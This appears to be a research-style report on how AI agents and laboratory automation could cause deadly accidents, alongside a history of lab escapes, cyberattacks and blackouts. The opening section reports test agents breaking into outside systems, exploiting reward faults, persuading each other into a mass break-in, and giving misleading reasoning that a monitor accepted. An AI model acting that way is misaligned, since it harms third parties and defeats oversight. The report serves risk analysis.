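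The third reading fits best. The agents had a task, met an obstacle and gave too little weight to the harm they might do getting round it, as the reckless agent does. The accidental meltdowns in the experiments by Jha and colleagues also began with a task that the agent could not finish as set. The habit may form during training. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found cases in which agents had received full reward after exploiting a fault in a task or its surroundings. Probing of this kind became more common over part of the research model's training.

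This kind of recklessness may be getting rarer. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real system.

This reading only partly answers the question of power-seeking. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions after serious incidents, and estimates this could take weeks or months.

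### Why many agents joined at once

Bostrom and colleagues model a group in which the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and they assume that agents make errors independently. The agents at Hugging Face, however, were mostly copies of one AI model and could persuade each other. One agent found working credentials and posted them. The next day it found a way to extract data, another agent confirmed the method, and hundreds stopped their own work to help. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took off, over 90% joined.

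The agent that refused to take part did not change the outcome, because the others could carry on without it. In one case, an objection did work. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, put the idea to the board, and dropped it when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The agents could restrain one another but rarely did, and the group was in the middle of a break-in when one of its members made this objection.

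This is a worse common-mode failure than a blind spot shared by copies of a model. An operator could limit the effect of a shared blind spot by giving the copies different jobs, but that helps less if one agent's discovery changes what the others are trying to do.

### How a deliberate break-in can cause unintended deaths

When an AI agent plans to break into a system, it usually plans only for what it needs from that system. The other consequences depend on how the system is built and who relies on it, and the agent may have no information about either.

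Mythos 5 deliberately published a harmful package, intending it to run on a fictional company's computers. The model did not choose any of the 15 real systems that ran the package, and it had no prior information about the security company whose database it entered. If one of the 15 systems had belonged to a hospital, and the hospital had found the package and shut down its network as a precaution, patients might have died because of the shutdown without the model ever receiving any information about the hospital.

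On July 4, OpenAI's package service failed under heavy load from agents that were using it for their own purposes. The outage is a real, small-scale example of agents breaking something they depended on and, like the AI in the dependence argument, had reason to protect.

The Mythos 5 case is hard to place among the grades of intention. The model foresaw the harm, since it wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that the internet was not real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A court might call this wilful blindness in a person and treat it much like knowledge. The model's written reasoning was also misleading, which makes such a case harder to investigate. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it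 missed this incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake.

### What the record leaves out

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from organisations that looked for them and chose to publish what they found. Hugging Face detected its own breach, but the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Those break-ins might never have been discovered if Anthropic had not gone through its old records. A company that has not searched for such incidents will have none to report, so it will look safer than one that has.

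The incidents also all come from unusual tests, in which the testers had removed safeguards and asked the model to attack something. An agent that handles invoices has less reason to break into a company, and it would normally run with monitoring that these agents lacked. But an agent at a water company might work for years with people who don't expect trouble, whereas tests are short and the people around them expect it.

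The record also gives no usable rate of such actions. Anthropic's first search found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), and the British institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (about one in 12). The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins among runs in which the model could have obtained internet access but may often not have, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action among runs in which it had provided access. OpenAI has published no comparable figure, and nobody has counted how often agents in ordinary commercial use exceed their instructions.

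Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap, because most of their entries come from news coverage. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry from July, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and another from September, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both appear to describe the same three breaches, so anyone counting entries would count those breaches twice. Both also attribute the breaches to misconfigured tests, as Anthropic did at first.

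Such databases are an even weaker guide to deaths. They include any kind of AI system, and the deaths people most often discuss, such as the one in Uber's 2018 crash, involve machines doing a single narrow job. A rising total could be due to more self-driving cars on the road and have nothing to do with agents. To be useful here, a database would have to record whether the system was pursuing a task over many steps, what it had permission to do, and whether anyone would have linked it to the death without the developer's disclosure.

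### What would have had to differ for people to die

The first difference is the system the agents reached. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold information about their test. A power station would have been no use to them, so the task gave some protection, but only by accident. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets with little idea of what they were. An agent employed at a chemical plant would not need to break in, because it would start its work beside the dangerous equipment.

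Slow responses also mattered less than they would have in a plant or a hospital. Hugging Face locked the agents out two days after they first ran code on its servers, and OpenAI took another week to work out that they were its own. Anthropic found its April incidents after about three months and its January incident after about seven. A data theft can go undetected for months without injuring anyone, but a reactor without cooling can become dangerous within hours, and a patient on the wrong dose of a drug may have less time than that. PyPI's automatic removal of the package was by far the quickest response in any of these cases, but 15 systems had already run the code.

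Finally, the people affected could shut down the systems involved. OpenAI took its package service offline on July 5 and restarted its tests two days later, and the main consequence was a delay to research. A hospital cannot suspend intensive care for two days. It can go back to paper charts and manual checks if it has kept the forms, the spare equipment and enough staff who know the routine. Past cyberattacks on hospitals give some idea of how well this works. Agents could weaken this fallback long before anything goes wrong, because an employer that relies on them to run a ward or a control room has less reason to keep paying people to practise working without them.

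## Laboratory accidents and the automation of biological research

None of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 is known to have reached anything infectious. Unlike a burst tank at a chemical plant, which kills people nearby, a pathogen can keep spreading after the error that released it is over, and one infected laboratory worker can start an epidemic. So far, people, not AI agents, have caused the known laboratory escapes.

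### The human record

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and online reports. It records 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. Most of the escapes infected nobody, though 12 reached the outside environment. Half of the 309 infections came from one type of *Salmonella*, and one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of them.

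The true numbers are higher. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. A later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain that increase, so the earlier review probably missed many cases, although the two may also have counted infections differently.

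The deadliest undisputed escape of a pathogen happened in 1979 at a Soviet military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) recounts that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran without it for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, and witnesses put the toll at about 105. Officials blamed contaminated meat, the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later.

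The SARS virus infected six laboratory workers in 2003 and 2004, after its main epidemic had ended. In Singapore, a student working with West Nile virus handled samples that also contained the SARS virus. In Taiwan, a researcher in a hurry to travel cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to a conference. The other four worked at one institute in Beijing, where a student had used a solution that the health ministry had not verified and failed to inactivate a sample properly. One of the four passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak ended at 11 cases.

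In the summer of 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and waste gas from its tanks carried live *Brucella* bacteria downwind. The first cases were detected in November at a nearby veterinary institute. A year later, the city had tested 68,571 people and confirmed 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. The city reported no deaths.

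The 1977 influenza is harder to classify. An H1N1 virus appeared in north-east China and then the Soviet Union, and it closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses normally keep changing as they spread, so the match suggests that somebody had stored this one. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to an accidental release and suspect vaccine research, but Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected this, and nobody has established which facility was responsible. Death estimates vary too widely to give a toll. The origin of a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which killed about 300 people, is also in doubt. The virus matched a strain from a local laboratory, but later outbreaks of the same lineage led investigators to reconsider.

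The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. The World Health Organization's advisory group considers natural spillover from animals the best-supported explanation, but it has not received all the information it needs to rule out a laboratory incident.

### How researchers calculate the risk

Much of the work on this risk came out of a dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird influenza transmissible between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Critics then tried to estimate how dangerous the work was. Their calculation multiplies five quantities:

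Expected deaths = laboratories × years × infections per laboratory-year × chance of onward spread × deaths if it spreads

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took a rate of two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the expected number of infections is 0.2. The chance of at least one is

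1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. An infection may go no further, as with five of the six SARS cases. Lipsitch and Galvani cite estimates of 5% to 60% for the chance that an accidental influenza infection starts an outbreak. At 10%, the programme would have about a 2% chance of causing an outbreak over the decade, and at 60% about 11%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, carried the calculation through to deaths. As *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, reports their figures, each laboratory-year has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of creating a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The two lower figures multiply to 200, so one of the lower figures in that account is probably a slip.)

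Ron Fouchier, who led one of the original ferret experiments, told a symposium that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. He later used the same data to estimate that, given the special precautions in his H5N1 work, there would be one laboratory-caused pandemic every 33 billion years.

Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may be a poor guide to one that takes more care. But his figure holds only if the precautions are in force, and precautions can lapse without anyone noticing, as with the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this has happened at his laboratory, and that its risk is then 0.01% a year, the low estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby. That possibility alone implies an average of one pandemic every ten million years, which is 3,300 times Fouchier's rate.

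The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made a more detailed assessment for the US government. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this type causes a pandemic. If the United States does a quarter of such research, as that paper assumes, the worldwide figure is 0.008% to 0.4% a year, which is still a 50-fold range. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on the assessment, later called for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

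Actual infections offer only a weak check on these numbers. American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these involved an infection, and none of the infected people passed it on. With so few cases, the chance of onward spread from each infection could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. The pathogens also differed from those in the influenza dispute.

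The formula also covers only releases in which an infected worker carries the pathogen out, as happened in Beijing. It omits releases through the air or drains. At Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou, the pathogen escaped through the air, and in 2007 foot-and-mouth virus reached English farms from a damaged drain at the Pirbright research site. These routes matter more as laboratories employ fewer people.

### What automated laboratories do now

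In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment and turns it into instructions, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next experiment. Researchers increasingly control the equipment through large language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that this demands more reliability than writing text does, because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a physical hazard.

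One of the largest published examples is a six-month project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company whose robotic laboratory customers can use remotely. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein using extract from broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports tests of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 small trays of 384 wells each. The cost per gram of protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422.

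People still did much of the work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe staff preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every program that controlled the robots. GPT-5 could only fill in a design within limits the staff had set, and software rejected any design that broke the rules or that the machines could not carry out. So many designs failed this check that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as the team needed.

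Of the 480 plates in the main experiment, two had serious design errors that the team discovered only after the machines had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars. This error rate of 0.4% is low and both mistakes were harmless, but a similar mistake in the strength of a disinfectant could leave a dangerous pathogen alive.

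Because the project used no live pathogen, it provides almost no evidence about containment. It shows that an AI system can plan hundreds of plates of experiments with little human help, and that people still do the jobs that bring them closest to the material.

### Fewer people near the pathogens

Automation could prevent many of the recorded accidents, because robots cannot be infected and can take over tasks such as injections that require workers to handle needles. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, such as unsuitable protective equipment, mishandled samples and poor handwashing. They attribute another 17% to needles, spills, splashes, broken vials and bites.

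Automation also means that people handle the material less often. Each plate in the Ginkgo experiment held 78 mixtures in four copies, so a technician loaded one tray instead of filling 312 wells by hand. Fatigue also matters less. WHO investigators found shifts of 12 to 14 hours at the Taiwan laboratory.

Automation should also improve record-keeping. Investigators found poor records in Singapore and Taiwan, whereas an automated laboratory can log which instrument moved each sample and when. Better control of equipment might have prevented the two largest airborne releases. A sensor could have kept the machines at Sverdlovsk switched off until someone fitted a filter, and an inventory system could have blocked the use of expired disinfectant at Lanzhou. Neither safeguard needs an AI agent, but an agent could watch thousands of such details that a busy manager would miss.

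If all this cut infections by three quarters, from 0.002 to 0.0005 per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infection in the example would fall from 18% to about 5%.

The actual reduction could be smaller, because "procedural error" includes choosing a bad procedure as well as carrying out a good one badly. An agent that relied on an unverified inactivation method would repeat the mistake made in Beijing, even if robots followed the method precisely. Automation might not have prevented the large *Salmonella* outbreak, because students would still learn to handle bacteria themselves. People must also clean and repair the machines, and a technician who opens a jammed instrument twice a year may be less practised at working safely than one who handles samples every day.

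### More experiments and less familiar products

As experiments get cheaper, people will run more of them. OpenAI writes that autonomous laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. If automation cut the infection rate by three quarters but the number of laboratories grew from 10 to 40, the chance of at least one infection in ten years would return to 18%. With 20 laboratories, it would be about 10%.

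The effect of more work within each laboratory is harder to estimate. Infections probably depend on how often people handle dangerous material, which a rate per laboratory-year doesn't account for. A hundredfold increase in reactions might require people to handle only a few times as many trays. But waste grows with the volume of work, and waste gas caused the infections in Lanzhou.

Automation could also change the chance of spread and the number of deaths, the later factors in the formula. Laboratories choose their precautions according to what they believe a sample contains. Nobody knew that the student in Singapore was handling anything other than West Nile virus. An agent that tries thousands of combinations may produce material that nobody has studied, and staff may choose precautions that suit the starting materials rather than the product. Most such material would probably be harmless,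 but deaths vary so much between outbreaks that a rare dangerous product could account for most of the expected toll.

An agent might also skip safety tests to save time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of an AI scientist that optimises for efficiency and omits the laboratory safety tests that should come before animal trials. Such an agent would be reckless, like those that broke into outside companies to pass a test, but it need not intend any harm.

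In the Ginkgo project, staff controlled which materials entered the building. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and the team added the ones it could buy. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were not for sale, so the experiments never included them. Such limits will weaken if agents are allowed to order materials or have them made.

### The same error in many laboratories

Faults have spread between sites before. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine containing live virus that its process had failed to inactivate. About 120,000 doses were contaminated, although the vaccine had passed the required safety tests. The incident left 164 people severely paralyzed and killed ten. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* describes a slower case, in which a strain stocked by several suppliers and many laboratories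 has repeatedly escaped into nature around the world.

AI agents could make such common-mode failures more frequent, because many laboratories may use the same model to plan their work. The effect on pandemic risk is not obvious. If ten laboratories each have a 2% chance of an infection over a decade, and each infection has a 10% chance of spreading, the chance of an outbreak is about 2% when the errors are independent. If all ten laboratories make the error together or not at all, there is a 2% chance of ten infections. The chance that at least one of the ten then spreads is 65%, so the overall chance of an outbreak is lower, at 1.3%.

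This comparison assumes that ten infections are no harder to contain than one. Beijing had to quarantine hundreds of people to stop a single chain of infection. Responders to simultaneous outbreaks in ten cities would compete for laboratories, hospital beds and experienced investigators, so each outbreak would be more likely to spread out of control. For a disease like anthrax, which rarely passes between people, the tolls from errors at ten sites would add up and could together exceed 50.

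Corrections can also spread between laboratories. After too much liquid was put in the plate, the team changed the checking software to prevent the mistake from recurring. A company that supplied the same check to 1,000 laboratories could protect all of them in a day, whereas Cutter's competitors could learn from its failure only through published reports. Wyeth, another manufacturer, had a similar failure in the same period, but the report stayed confidential.

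### Who would notice

Laboratories often discover an escape because somebody falls ill. All six SARS infections were discovered through sick or infected workers and their contacts. A laboratory with hardly any staff would lose this warning, and a release through its drains or vents might continue until people outside became ill. In Lanzhou, it took about three months for people outside to become ill, even though the factory was fully staffed.

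Agents can notice some problems. In its first round of notes, GPT-5 identified as a problem the large differences between wells that should have given the same result. Staff then changed several ingredients, and the results became more consistent. But GPT-5 had only the instruments' measurements, so it could not have detected a smell or a puddle under a cabinet unless someone had installed a sensor for it. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tests AI systems on recognising and planning around laboratory hazards, found that current models still have significant difficulty interpreting complex risks.

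An agent must also report what it notices, which the agents in the meltdown experiments and at Hugging Face often failed to do. People are not reliably better at this. Workers at Sverdlovsk had complained about clogged filters before the accident, and people at the Pirbright site knew that the drains were damaged. A better sensor would not have helped in either place, because people had already noticed the problem and nobody acted on it.

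### Safeguards that do not depend on the AI's motives

Sealed cabinets, filtered air and treated waste protect people whether a careless student, a confused agent or a hostile one caused the release, provided that someone maintains them. The surest form of containment is to avoid making a dangerous pathogen at all. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that researchers could answer many questions about influenza with single proteins, or with viruses that cannot reproduce, without creating a new strain that could spread. A funder could apply the same principle to automation by keeping agents away from pathogens with pandemic potential until the agents have a safety record with milder ones.

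Automatic checks before each run are a second barrier. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first simulates each experiment and blocks it if it would exceed a container's capacity, cause a collision or combine chemicals that react dangerously. An agent cannot bypass such limits by argument, but engineers have to think of each limit in advance. The plate of sugars passed Ginkgo's checks because it required nothing the machines could not do.

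In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences before they fill it. This is mainly meant to stop people who want a weapon, but it would also stop an agent that ordered something hazardous without recognising it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that a separate AI overseer screen whatever agents send to a remote laboratory. The overseer should not run on the agent's own model, and a human expert should check doubtful orders. Screening does nothing about a natural pathogen already in the laboratory's freezer.

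Human approval works best when reviewers have few decisions to make. The Ginkgo experiment averaged fewer than three plates a day, with 480 over six months, and one scientist could review that many carefully. At 100 times that pace, the scientist would have less than two minutes per plate in an eight-hour day and would soon be approving plates without reading them. It would be better to reserve human approval for steps that affect containment, such as bringing in a new organism, changing a method of inactivation or moving material to a less secure room.

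Whoever approves these steps also needs to be accountable for them. The two organisations that shared the Pirbright site each blamed the other for the leak. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions. One company may supply the model, another the robots and a university the research question, and none of them may think it is responsible for the laboratory's drains.

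Laboratories could also test staff regularly for infections instead of waiting for symptoms. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* examines this approach in high-containment laboratories, on the grounds that a small yearly risk at each site grows large over many sites and years. Where machines have replaced most of the staff, regular tests of waste water and exhaust air would have to take over part of this screening.

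Nobody can yet say whether automated laboratories are safer than ordinary ones. Blacksell and colleagues could count infections, but no register records how many hours people worked or how many samples they handled, so there is no good rate to compare against. The argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier suggests how much one is needed. Automated laboratories already log every run. If regulators required them to report accidents along with the number of runs and the number of times a person handled the material, regulators would have a measured accident rate for these laboratories within a few years.

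## Cyber incidents and infrastructure failures that cost lives

A computer fault can kill only through something people depend on, such as a hospital ward, a heating system or the valves on a tank of poisonous gas. Software has failed or spread out of control on a huge scale several times, but most of those incidents killed few people or none. Some power cuts and a leak from a single tank killed far more.

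### Software that went further than planned

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the program to take up little of each computer's capacity. He tried to limit how often it copied itself onto a machine that already had it, but set the limit far too loosely. Copies piled up and brought machines to a halt at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A common estimate, which began as a guess, is that the program affected 6,000 computers, a tenth of those then connected. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but network congestion delayed the message until it was too late.

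NotPetya, released on June 27, 2017, was far more destructive. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and put the total damage at around $10 billion. The American and British governments attribute it to the Russian military and say its target was Ukraine. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. It also spread to multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* describes how Maersk found the only surviving copy of data it needed to rebuild its network at its office in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost some of its most important systems for about a week. Any deaths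 there would have been unintended, although the attack was deliberate.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe from outside. Most of the affected services returned within six hours. CrowdStrike disputed the researchers' method, and no health authority appears to have linked a death to the outage.

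### Deaths in hospitals

The best evidence that digital failures kill patients comes from ransomware. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They found 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals.

McGlave and colleagues compared patients who were in an attacked hospital on the day it discovered the attack with patients it had discharged in the previous five weeks. People in a hospital on any given day are sicker on average than those who have already gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at unaffected hospitals elsewhere in the state and attributed the extra difference at the attacked hospitals to the attack.

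In hospitals hit by ransomware, the death rate among patients already admitted rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 130 patients, a relative increase of 20.7%. The result was only marginally significant, since a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, it was between 36% and 55%, depending on the comparison group. The version published in 2026 reports an overall increase of 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

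However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened the deaths of people who had only weeks to live, or delayed discharges so that some patients died in hospital instead of at home. The 30-day result weakens the case that attacks took many years of life, but it does not rule out some loss.

In a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, the same researchers estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or less than one per attack. At their estimated rates, an attack would have to hit hospitals with a total of 4,200 to 6,500 Medicare inpatients to kill 50 of them. The largest attack in the study affected 22 hospitals. To reach that total, they would have needed an average of 190 to 300 Medicare inpatients each, which is more than most American hospitals have.

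Neighbouring hospitals help limit deaths when a hospital is attacked. In the first week of an attack, patient numbers at the affected hospitals fell by 17–25% and ambulance arrivals by 26%. Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, with no detected increase in deaths there. A failure that disabled every hospital in a region would remove this protection.

The attack on Synnovis in June 2024 came closer to doing so, because Synnovis ran blood tests for much of south-east London. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists five hospital and community trusts and the family doctors of six boroughs among those affected. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. One patient died unexpectedly, and the hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors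 that contributed to the death. Claims Journal (2025) described this as the first time health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

That confirmation took a year. In an earlier case, a woman died in 2020 after a cyberattack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway because she was so ill. If a delay slightly increases the risk to thousands of patients, investigations of individual deaths will miss most of the harm. Statistical studies can detect such harm, but they cannot identify the victims, and their estimates are imprecise.

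### Deaths in blackouts

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 started with several small failures in Ohio. At 2:14 pm, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, stopped working without any indication. The American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that the main server then failed, and that the backup server took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers but did not confirm with the control room that the alarms were working again.

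Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The regional coordinator might have spotted the danger, but one of its engineers had switched off the automatic updating of a monitoring program while he corrected an error, then gone to lunch without switching it back on. Shortly after 4 pm, the failure spread from Ohio across eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes, and about 50 million people lost power. The alarm fault came from an extremely rare coincidence of timing in the alarm software. The manufacturer said the same software had run for over three million hours without anyone seeing the fault.

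New York City was without power for up to 29 hours in hot weather. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that about 90 more people than usual died there, with accidental deaths up 122% and deaths from other causes up 25%.

In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment while demand for heating soared. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers, and later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that might have taken weeks to repair. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for several days. The cuts worsened the shortage by disconnecting gas facilities that supplied the power stations. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated from death records that between 426 and 978 more people than usual had died. Both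 figures include some deaths that would have happened even with the power on, such as those on icy roads.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was larger but shorter. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, voltage on the Spanish grid had been fluctuating since 10:30 that morning. Operators could lower it with devices called shunt reactors, but had to connect them manually, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Within the next minute or so, high voltage made generators in southern and western Spain disconnect, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. The peninsula was cut off from the French and Moroccan grids just 24 seconds after the first major loss. An automatic system began disconnecting customers to save the grid, but it could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

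ENTSO-E found no single root cause for the blackout, and Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack, according to AP. The blackout closely resembles what Perrow called a normal accident, because equipment that protected individual generators helped bring down the whole grid. Some equipment was also at fault, since many protection settings did not meet requirements.

The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout lasted about ten hours in most places, and up to 16 in some regions according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Officials confirmed eight deaths, four of them from fires or from fumes produced by improvised heating, lighting or power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths over three days than it would have had without the blackout, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. The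 expected number came from a statistical model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the excess deaths. Portugal had no clear increase.

The Spanish figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Over the full week, the estimate falls to 72 extra deaths and the range includes zero, perhaps because some of the people who died were already close to death. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths, with a range that also included zero, and noted several comparable rises in previous years without a blackout. The Spanish blackout probably crossed the threshold of 50 deaths, but nobody could prove it from the individual cases.

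### Bhopal and the danger of a full tank

The worst industrial release on record resulted from a short failure at a single site. On the night of December 2–3, 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Water had entered the tank and started a violent reaction. The company blamed sabotage, while other investigators blamed poor maintenance and design. The tank's refrigeration was switched off, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was disconnected for repairs, and the equipment meant to neutralise the gas lacked the capacity for so much of it.

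Thousands of people lived beside the plant, and many were asleep. The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and the state government later raised it to 3,787. Some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. The government has recorded more than half a million injuries.

An AI agent could cause a disaster on this scale by controlling a single plant, if the plant's protective equipment was already out of service and people lived close by. Most places where an agent might work have no comparable hazard, so a safety inspector would learn more from where an agent operates than from how many copies are in use.

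### Why duration and weather matter more than the number of machines

The number of computers or customers affected is a poor guide to the number of deaths:

| Event | What failed | How long | Conditions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | Paper and manual backups | None confirmed |
| Synnovis attack, 2024 | One laboratory company's systems | Months | Other laboratories took urgent tests | 1 confirmed |
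| Spain, 2025 | Power for about 47 million people | 10 to 16 hours | Mild | About 167 (28 to 300) |
| New York City, 2003 | Power for 8 million people | Up to 29 hours | Hot | About 90 |
| Texas, 2021 | Power for 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to several days | Freezing | 246 official, 426 to 978 estimated |
| Bhopal, 1984 | One storage tank | One night | Dense housing nearby | Thousands |

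The blackout estimates imply about 4 deaths per million people affected in Spain and 11 in New York. If 12 million people lost power in Texas, the rate there was about 20 using the official count and nearly 60 using the midpoint of BuzzFeed's range. A blackout would have to affect about 14 million people to kill 50 at the Spanish rate, but only 2.5 million at the official Texas rate.

We cannot separate the effects of duration and weather from three events, because the longest of these blackouts was also the coldest. The 167 deaths in Spain were equal to nearly 5% of all the deaths that García-García and colleagues expected over those three days (Konstantinoudis and Riou give 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their own total). In New York, even deaths from natural causes rose by 25%. The New York outage lasted two or three times as long as the Spanish one, but the increase in deaths was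 at least five times as large, which hints that duration was not the only factor. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mild weather may explain why their estimate is lower than those for other blackouts.

The way these failures cause deaths also supports this explanation. Backup batteries and generators run down after hours or days, and a home cools gradually. A person who uses an oxygen machine may have a spare cylinder for one evening but not for three days. In mild weather, losing heating or air conditioning for ten hours is only unpleasant for most people. Bhopal is an exception because the gas itself was lethal and left no time for a fallback to help.

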